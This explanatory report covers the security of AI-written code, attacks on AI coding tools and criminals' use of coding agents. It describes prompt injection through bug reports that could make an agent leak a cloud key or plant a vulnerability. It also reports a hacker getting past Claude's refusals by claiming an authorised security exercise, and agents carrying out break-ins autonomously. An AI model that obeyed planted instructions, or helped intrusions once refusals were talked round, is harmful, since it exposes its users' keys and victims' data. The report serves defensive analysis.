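AI and human code are harder to compare in working projects because nobody writes the same change twice. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched code that an AI had probably written with similar human code. Changes involving AI were smaller but needed more follow-up work. *VibeGuard* also cites a CodeRabbit figure that AI-generated code has 1.7 times as many issues as human code. That figure covers issues of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities,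 and CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits when customers worry about such issues.

### Programmers with and without an assistant

People often edit a model's code, so the fairest test compares similar people working with and without an assistant. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* People with an assistant based on Codex wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

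The results of *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) were much less worrying. In the study, 58 student programmers wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with an AI assistant. The assisted group introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the unassisted group. The studies used different tasks and old models, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

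In a more recent experiment, 44 professionals completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. According to Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, Copilot improved some aspects of the code's functionality but didn't significantly improve its security, and many participants failed to notice that their solutions were still insecure. This supports the worry about trust, because programmers who see that an assistant has made a program work better have some reason to worry less about its security.

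Too much trust may not be the whole problem, since many developers evidently skip checking AI-generated code despite their doubts, perhaps for lack of time. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) quotes an industry report in which 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code, while fewer than half consistently checked it. The paper reviews 24 studies of AI code quality and finds both improvements and risks, with results that depended on the task, the prompt and the programmer's experience.

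### Flaws in public projects

Surikov cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public repositories that developers had attributed to AI tools. Static analysis found at least one known type of flaw in 12.1% of them. This is far below the laboratory rates, as expected, since many of the files do nothing risky.

Even security-related changes often contain flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 853 new Semgrep findings across 675 such changes. The most common type was a text-matching rule so inefficient that an attacker could tie up the server by sending text that is slow to match.

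The highest figure comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and accepts the code without reading it closely. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications it examined, and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. But a whole application has many chances to go wrong. Suppose that one function in a hundred has a flaw and that flaws occur independently. The chance that an application with 240 functions has at least one is

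1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 0.91

A 91% rate per application is therefore compatible with a 1% rate per function. Large applications written entirely by people might do no better.

Some flaws stay in the code for a long time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) measures this in more than 6,000 repositories. The researchers scanned the code just before and after each AI-written change to separate new problems from old ones, then checked whether each new problem remained in the latest version. Improta and colleagues cite a large study of AI-written changes in which a substantial share of the problems were never fixed.

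### Counting CVEs

Somebody has confirmed the flaw behind each CVE, whereas a scanner finding may never matter to an attacker. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* searches public security notices for flaws that AI-written code introduced. By 24 March 2026 it had checked 46,831 notices and linked 78 to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity.

One of these affected OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can connect to their chat services. When a chat message included a file, OpenClaw put an identifier supplied from outside straight into the file's path, so an attacker who controlled the identifier could write files outside the intended folder. This is path traversal, the same type of flaw as in the dentist's invoice page.

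The 78 cases are a minimum. The laboratory's researchers can recognise AI-written code only if the tool has left a trace, such as a label on the change, and many projects remove those traces. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said that OpenClaw had more than 300 security notices and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded, but that his group could confidently link only about 20 of those notices to AI. He estimated that the true total across all projects was 5 to 10 times the 74 cases detected at the time, or roughly 370 to 740.

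The count also doesn't show that AI code is rarely at fault. The 78 cases make up 0.17% of the 46,831 notices, but Zhao stressed that the rest weren't necessarily about human-written code. Cases rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code or better labelling would produce such a rise even if the code's quality stayed the same. The most recently listed cases are also somewhat uncertain, because the laboratory used GPT-5.4 to verify them.

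### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from opening 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

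AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. They regard the effects at this company as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment in review fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

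The share of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11% to 32%. If these shares and the 3.1-fold growth in volume are measured from about the same date, the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11).

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are weak measures of security. The vulnerable appointment search works normally for the receptionist, so nobody has a reason to undo it until someone finds or exploits the flaw.

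The number of reversals can also rise while their share of pull requests stays steady or falls. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI adoption had multiplied the number of reversals per developer by 1.4 and the number of all pull requests by 1.8.

Other studies have mixed findings on whether AI-written changes get less attention than human ones. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than human ones, even though projects merged the agents' requests faster.

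*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in a study of 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from the habits of certain prolific developers. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, so the extra volume of code may be reducing how closely people review all code.

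### Multiplying it out

A simple formula combines these findings:

flaws released = V × d × m

V is the volume of new code, d is the number of flaws per unit of code, and m is the share of those flaws that review misses. In an invented example, a company that makes software for clinics writes 100,000 lines a year with one flaw in every 2,000 lines, and review misses 60% of the flaws. The code contains 50 flaws, and 30 reach the clinics.

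If the company doubles its output with AI, while flaws per line and the share that review misses stay the same, it would release 60 flaws. To get back to 30, it would have to halve the flaws per line or cut the share that review misses from 60% to 30%.

The figures from He and colleagues show how weaker review could add to this. Let h be the share of changes that a person reviews and c the share of flaws that person catches. Let b and a be the same shares for an automated reviewer. If the two catch flaws independently, then

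m = (1 − hc)(1 − ba)

If human reviewers catch half of the flaws in the changes they review, then, leaving automated review aside, the fall in human review coverage from 89% to 68% raises m, the share of flaws that review misses, from 0.555 to 0.66. Combined with a doubling of output, this increases the number of released flaws 2.4-fold.

With automated review coverage rising from 19% to 84%, the automated reviewer would need to catch about 23% of the flaws in the code it reviews to offset the loss of human review, and about 76% to offset the doubled output as well. Both rates would need to be higher if it tends to miss the same subtle flaws as people do.

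The formula counts only new flaws. The number of flaws in use also depends on how quickly people and AI tools find and fix old ones, and at this company bug-fix pull requests rose faster than pull requests overall. Some of the extra code may also never run where an attacker can reach it.

Even so, the example suggests that the amount of code matters, as well as the disputed question of whether models write worse code than people. Claude Opus 4.8's rate on the difficult tasks was about a third higher than the human rate. If the same increase applied to all of the clinic company's code and its output stayed the same, the number of released flaws would rise from 30 to 40. If the company instead doubled its output with code no worse than a person's, the number would rise to 60.

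## Attacks on coding tools and their users

Attackers can exploit flaws in released programs, but they can also attack programmers through the tools that write their code. A coding agent is a useful target because it reads text from strangers, can run commands, and often has access to its user's passwords and keys.

Suppose a company that makes booking software for dental clinics uses an AI agent to fix bugs. Anyone can submit a bug report, and the agent reads them all. It runs on a programmer's laptop, which also holds the key to the company's cloud account. An attacker who can influence the agent through a bug report may get that key without breaking into the laptop, and the key gives access to every clinic's records.

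Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, warned in September 2026 that criminals were targeting coding tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes one gang, UNC6780, that collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Buyers may want cheap access to models or to run their own attacks, and the victim pays for the use. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

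### Instructions hidden in text

In a prompt injection against the booking company, the attacker submits a believable bug report that also contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it. The agent opens the report as part of its job, and the instruction enters the same sequence of tokens as the programmer's request. If the model follows it, the agent might post the cloud key in a public reply or add a vulnerability to the code it is fixing. The attacker can also put the instruction in a web page or in a comment in a downloaded file.

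The attack on the appointment search worked in a similar way, but prepared statements can stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no separation that strict. Developers can label which text comes from the user and which from a file, and train the model to follow only the user, but this training just makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the file.

A low failure rate may not be enough, because attackers can try many times. Suppose a model ignores 99% of injected instructions. If an attacker plants 100 different ones and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

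1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Similar attempts would tend to fail together, which lowers this figure. But an attacker can test instructions on their own copy of the agent and plant only the ones that work.

It is therefore safer to assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and to limit what the agent can do when it does. If the agent can't read the cloud key, or can't send anything to the outside world, the theft fails. The agent could still write a vulnerability into the code, and a reviewer would have to catch it.

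Some attacks involve an AI coding tool without deceiving its model. In 2025, hackers persuaded a developer at a cryptocurrency organisation to download an archive for a supposed open-source project. According to Google's account, quoted in The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026), the developer opened the archive in an AI-assisted code editor and ended up running malicious code from it, so this isn't evidence of prompt injection. The hackers then moved into the company's cloud systems, found poorly protected database passwords, and used them to reset the logins of several high-value accounts.

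### Settings files that run commands

A coding assistant can load settings from a file in the project folder, which lets a team share one setup. Some settings make the assistant run a command when it starts. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore run a command on the computer of each programmer who opens the project.

Google reported in November 2026 that hackers had used this method against cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. It suspects a North Korean group that it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. According to Help Net Security, the hackers posed as recruiters with AI-generated photos, invited their targets to fake online meetings, and got them to run "diagnostic" scripts. Once inside, they changed Claude Code's settings files in the firms' internal projects. When a programmer launched Claude Code, it downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to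 a computer.

The tampering helped the attackers spread after they had first got in another way. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) explains that people who copied the project and opened Claude Code in it fetched the malware themselves. The attackers gained whatever access each of those programmers had.

Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack, because the command ran as soon as the program started. The attack fails if the assistant won't run commands from a project's settings until the user has approved them, or if the team checks changes to settings files as carefully as changes to code. Programmers can easily overlook such changes. To make the access tokens they created look routine, the hackers named them after Microsoft Copilot, and UNC6780's malware hides files in the folders that coding assistants use.

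### Packages that models invent

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can look for names that models often invent and publish malware under one of them. If a programmer or an agent then installs the package on a model's suggestion, the attacker's code runs on the computer they are using. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

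The original study, by Spracklen and colleagues, used 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall share as 19.7%.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026, about 40,000 to each. In November, Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries and counted a package as invented if it did not exist when the model named it.

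| Model | Invented share of packages named | Responses with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package and the lowest per response, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

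The best commercial model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best result barely changed in two years. Open models did improve, and DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as the commercial ones. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them. But Churilov tested models answering from memory, and an agent that looks packages up before using them could avoid many of these mistakes.

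Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the smallest Qwen model invented 47.9% of the packages it named, and a larger one invented 27.6%. The rate also fell with size for the DeepSeek and Gemma models, from just under 40% to about 20%.

The way a user asks also matters. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with prompts from a user who claimed to be on a deadline and to need help with a package that didn't exist. Sixteen of them answered as if it did. MiniMax-M3 invented the fewest packages overall, but in answer to a similar question it attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft. A user who believed that would have little reason to check the registry.

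An attacker who wants to publish malware under a package name that models invent needs a name that comes up repeatedly. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that newer models, given prompts from real users, invented 21 of the 325 different JavaScript packages they named, but each invented name appeared only once. Churilov asked far more questions and found 104 names that all five models he tested invented. A malicious package under one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies. He estimates that a search as large as his would cost an attacker about $1,160.

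So far, few people seem to have registered invented names. Of the 2,282 in the study, 25 were registered within about six months. One of these carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using them.

His list of shared names was also public by accident for most of that time, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts attackers. Someone registered only one of the 104 names, and that package was empty. The rate was about the same for unpublished names, but the study was too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase.

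About 3% of responses contained an invented package name, and about 1% of the invented names were later registered. If the registered names came up as often as the others, roughly one response in 3,000 named a package that somebody later registered, and only some of those registrations were hostile. An attacker could reach more users by registering the names that models invent most often. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

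The simplest package check tests whether the package exists. This mostly prevents harmless errors, since installing an unregistered name fails anyway. Once an attacker has registered the name, the package passes the check. *PackMonitor* proposes checking names while the model is still writing, but any check of this kind is limited by the quality of its list of valid packages.

A company is better protected if it allows only packages that its own staff have approved, but programmers then have to wait whenever they need a new one. This doesn't stop every attack. UNC6780 has used stolen access to publish infected versions of real packages, and those versions pass automated trust checks.

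Registries can also block names. Four of the 16 JavaScript names on Churilov's shared list are in a section of npm reserved for one organisation, so outsiders can't register them, but anyone could register the other 12. Under PyPI's rules, 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list were still available. Blocking invented names barely inconveniences programmers, since no real packages use them.

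### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in digital currency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's initial report, published on 3 November, mentions AI tools twice. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters story, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) give the company's sequence of events:

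- In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues.
- In September, a second engineer went through interviews for a fake job and downloaded a "coding assignment" that contained malware.
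- On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script that started the theft. Withdrawals continued for nearly four hours.

Binance has confirmed that an internal AI tool was one step in the attack. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". This is the company's own account, and outside investigators have yet to confirm it. Binance hired security firms to audit its systems but had given no completion date as of early December, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denies, but that attribution doesn't corroborate the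 AI tool's role.

Reuters doesn't explain what the tool was or how it gave the attackers control. They may have used prompt injection, or the tool may have let anyone with a login access other engineers' computers. The National says the attackers gained control of the two engineers' "wallets", but Reuters and The Block refer to systems and devices, which fits the later use of stolen credentials better.

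Access may have been too broad. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's other chief executive, Yi He, said in late November that the company would tighten employees' access after loosening some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. But a remark about general policy doesn't show that looser permissions made the theft possible.

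The June incident is clearer. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that the tampered program appeared in a search advertisement above the real one. Gadget's *Claude AI popularity inspires hackers* (2026) describes a similar trap that the security company Kaspersky found in March, in which an advertisement for "Claude Code download" led to a copy of the official instructions that installed malware. In both cases the attackers exploited demand for AI coding tools and did not need a model to malfunction.

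### Permissions, isolation and approval

Limiting an agent's permissions helps however an attacker gets in. The booking company's agent can work on a test database of invented patients, with a key that expires after an hour. The real patients' records are then safe from that agent, whatever instructions it follows, but the agent can't investigate a bug that appears only with real data. A daily spending limit on AI accounts would have reduced the losses Mandiant saw, though it would also stop legitimate work on a busy day.

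The protection from restricting permissions depends on which ones remain. At Binance, one of the compromised computers had permission to start new programs on the company's servers, and the attackers used that permission in the theft. If starting a program had required a second person's approval, stolen credentials alone might not have been enough to carry out the theft.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox. In the ETH Zurich experiments, cutting off the network kept GPT-5.6 Sol from fetching projects' original code. The experiments involved no attacker, so they didn't measure protection against prompt injection, but the same restriction would keep an agent from sending a stolen key to an outside server. It would also keep the agent from installing packages or reading documentation online.

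Many tasks need some network access, and allowing only a short list of sites is a reasonable compromise. But if strangers can post on one of those sites, an attacker might be able to collect stolen data there. Isolation also has to be set up properly. In the 2025 cryptocurrency theft, the hackers broke out of a container that was running with high privileges.

Requiring a person to approve each action takes the most time, and how well it protects depends on that person's attention. Someone who sees fifty harmless requests in a day may not read the next one. At the software company that set out to double its output, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as the volume grew. Reviewing code is different from approving commands, but similar fatigue seems likely. Some dangerous requests look safe even to an attentive person, such as a request to install a package that the model has credited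 to Microsoft.

Approval works better when requests are rare. If the agent can run tests and edit files freely inside a sandbox, the programmer needs to review only actions that reach outside it, such as using a live password or publishing code.

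## Attackers' use of coding models

Criminals and spies use coding models to write malware, search for weak points and, since 2025, carry out large parts of break-ins. There is good evidence that this speeds up attacks and lets one attacker reach many more targets. There is some evidence that people with little skill can now carry out successful attacks, but much less evidence that the attacks are of a new kind. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm the models have added.

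### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a criminal wants the patient records held by the company that makes booking software for dental clinics. The attack might go through these stages:

1. Preparation: the attacker writes or buys malware and builds fake login pages.
2. Reconnaissance: he finds out which of the company's computers he can reach from the internet and what software they run.
3. Initial access: he gets into one of them with a stolen password or an unpatched vulnerability.
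4. Privilege escalation: he turns an ordinary account's access into an administrator's.
5. Lateral movement: he moves from computer to computer until he reaches the database.
6. Exfiltration: he copies the records out.
7. Impact: he locks the database and demands a ransom.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67% had used Claude to write malware and 65% to disguise files or code, but only 6.5% for lateral movement within a network. The sample includes only attackers who used Anthropic's models and whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

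The later stages are becoming more common. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They didn't multiply the points because someone who built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero. The score therefore measures how worrying the misuse looks and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

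### What models can do in tests

In 2021, Chen and colleagues judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, though they expected stronger models to change this. As late as August 2025, Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said she hadn't "seen anybody find something novel" with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'*.

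The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how far models get in attacking a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into.

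The institute also tracks the time horizon for cyber tasks. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that the newest models were ahead of even the faster trend.

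OpenAI rates its models' cyber capabilities. It calls a model "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in September. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so the rating doesn't describe what ordinary customers can do with it.

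Real attackers have often managed with weaker models. One ransomware gang used Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, a 2025 model well behind Anthropic's best.

### Counting the reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public database of cyberattacks with reported or credibly suspected AI use. It listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. The last column of the table counts cases in which the AI reportedly carried out attack work autonomously or semi-autonomously, rather than assisting a person.

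| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The database grades each case by the strength of the evidence that AI was used. In 146 "confirmed" cases, the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator reported AI use and had evidence such as recovered prompts. In 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The other 33 cases are "suspected", with thin or second-hand evidence. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so even a confirmed case may rest on one company's account. The grades don't measure how much difference the AI made.

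Many of the early entries in the database are frauds that used cloned voices or fake video calls rather than coding models. The database also counts published reports, so its totals depend on what people noticed and wrote up. Interest in AI hacking grew a great deal in 2026, which would raise the count even if attackers had changed nothing.

The detailed cases also overrepresent careless attackers. Researchers learned of several of them because the attackers had left their own servers open to the internet. Such cases are unusually well documented, while skilled spies who use the same models but secure their servers are much less likely to appear in the record.

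### Agents that carry out attacks

The first widely discussed case was a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002. According to Guru and colleagues, the attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They connected Claude Code to existing penetration testing tools, which security testers use to find flaws in a system by trying to break into it. Claude then ran the commands and made decisions itself, from scouting targets to stealing data.

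GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score but used only 30 recognised techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think it differed from those accounts in how it chained the techniques together. Critics doubted the original report. Geeky Gadgets relays their complaints that Anthropic gave few technical details and no indicators of compromise, which are traces other defenders could look for in their own networks.

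Later cases have better outside evidence. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source AI tool popular with hackers, and watched people use it. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, describes the most active user. This Chinese-speaking hacker gave his agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and had them attack more than 1,200 websites. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, usually after about 23 hours of attempts.

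In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel. They reported getting in through it after hours of trial and error. Reuters identified victims from the hacker's data but couldn't establish how much information he took. SharkNinja, one of the victims, said the attack had affected a separate site that held only product support information.

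ARTEX, a tool that a developer published in July 2026 for authorised testing, has drawn the most official attention. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and agents running on outside models turn it into commands. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that attackers have used it since at least August against targets including banks, governments and hospitals. The most common models on the attackers' systems were DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no observable resistance to requests framed as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies remain available.

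iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists some of the cases. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. A Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

An attack on customers of ConnectWise's backup service led to "attempted sign-ins" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts, according to a later version of the FBI's alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 actual compromises, about 7% of the attempts. The widely repeated claim that the attack "enabled access" to all of these accounts comes from the first version of the alert and needs correcting.

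As late as September, Google's threat intelligence group had not seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google reported that it had since found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. When a software maker releases a patch, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, identifies the flaw the patch fixes, drafts an exploit and runs it against sites that may not have installed the patch. No person has to approve any of these steps. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

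The server also held stolen data, so the operator had victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't give the number of victims or establish that an exploit written by the system led to any of the thefts. A comment in the settings called the system a "pilot". The finding is good evidence that someone had automated the process of going from a patch to an attempted break-in, but weak evidence about how well the system worked.

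In all these cases, a person chose to attack, unlike in the intrusions by AI developers' own agents listed in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

### Whether more people can attack

In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS described a hacker whose complete working folder it had obtained. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the folder held records of more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, full of typing errors and vague requests such as "recon this". Claude balked nine times and Codex once, but the hacker got round this by claiming to be running an authorised security exercise. He broke into at least 14 companies.

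The attacker was evidently not an expert, since he also used the same stolen copy of Claude to edit a résumé that had his real name on it. There is no sign that he made any money. One machine he breached was linked to a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the wallet's keys were encrypted.

The FBI likewise says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks. This is plausible, but before coding agents existed, novices could download ready-made hacking tools, and some of them broke into systems. A controlled trial that gave agents to some novices and only ordinary tools to others would be better evidence. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said that the barriers were falling for everyday criminals, while well-funded state groups kept an edge in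 long, targeted operations.

The number of attacks can also grow without any new attackers, because agents make each attempt cheaper. An attack is worth trying when

p × g > c

Here p is the chance of success, g is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of trying one target. Fagerland estimated that the campaign against 1,200 sites used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which puts c at about $4 per site. With p at about 1 in 12, the hacker would cover his token costs if each breach earned him about $50.

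If he had instead paid someone $40 an hour for the same 23 hours of work, each breach would have cost $920, even with no failed attempts. At that rate, a small clinic whose records sell for $300 is worth attacking only with agents. The computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran also says in Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, that agents cost a fraction of what human attackers do. The $50 leaves out servers, the hacker's own time and the work of turning a breach into money, which may be the hardest part.

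### Whether attacks are faster

Incident responders and government agencies have reported much faster attacks:

- In the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant investigated a case in which an attacker used a coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of logins in less than six hours. According to Help Net Security, the attacker got thousands of them.
- Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI.
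- In one campaign against Indian companies, agents cut the time from initial access to final impact from days to a few hours. India's computer emergency agency reported this, as The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) relates.

The security firm Gambit studied 28 chat sessions in which a ransomware gang, Aur0ra, used the coding tool Cursor in attacks on seven companies. A Gambit researcher guessed that Cursor's agent made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster (Satter, 2026, *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*). Reuters couldn't independently determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. The cases described here are the striking ones, so typical gains may be smaller.

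Attacks in general have also sped up, though not necessarily because of AI. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the security company CrowdStrike, gives an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes for 2025. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another. It can also fall when criminals steal better passwords or become more practised.

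Attackers' speed matters most just after a software maker releases a patch, because the patch gives them clues to the flaw. Suppose the booking company installs patches 14 days after release. If attackers need 10 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 4 days, but if they need only one day, it is exposed for 13.

Something similar happened with PaperCut, a program for managing printers. According to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, researchers had working AI-written exploits for two of its flaws within a day. Four days later an attacker, who had probably used AI too, used exploits for the same flaws against hundreds of organisations. Attackers could exploit flaws quickly before coding agents existed, but each flaw took more skilled work.

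### Whether attacks are of new kinds

Most of the attackers' methods are familiar. TrendAI, a security company, examined three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that three attackers relied on AI to quite different degrees. One divided nearly the whole process among 44 agents, which probed at least 19 organisations. Another used a model to help plan and write tools but did most of the work himself, and got into a server that still had its default password. The third used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

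TrendAI concluded that AI had increased the attackers' workforce but that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Google agrees that the mechanics of the intrusions are unchanged. Guru and colleagues' data fit this view, since all 13,873 actions they recorded fell into existing categories of attack technique. But they argue that the categories lack an important entry for an agent that plans an operation and changes course by itself.

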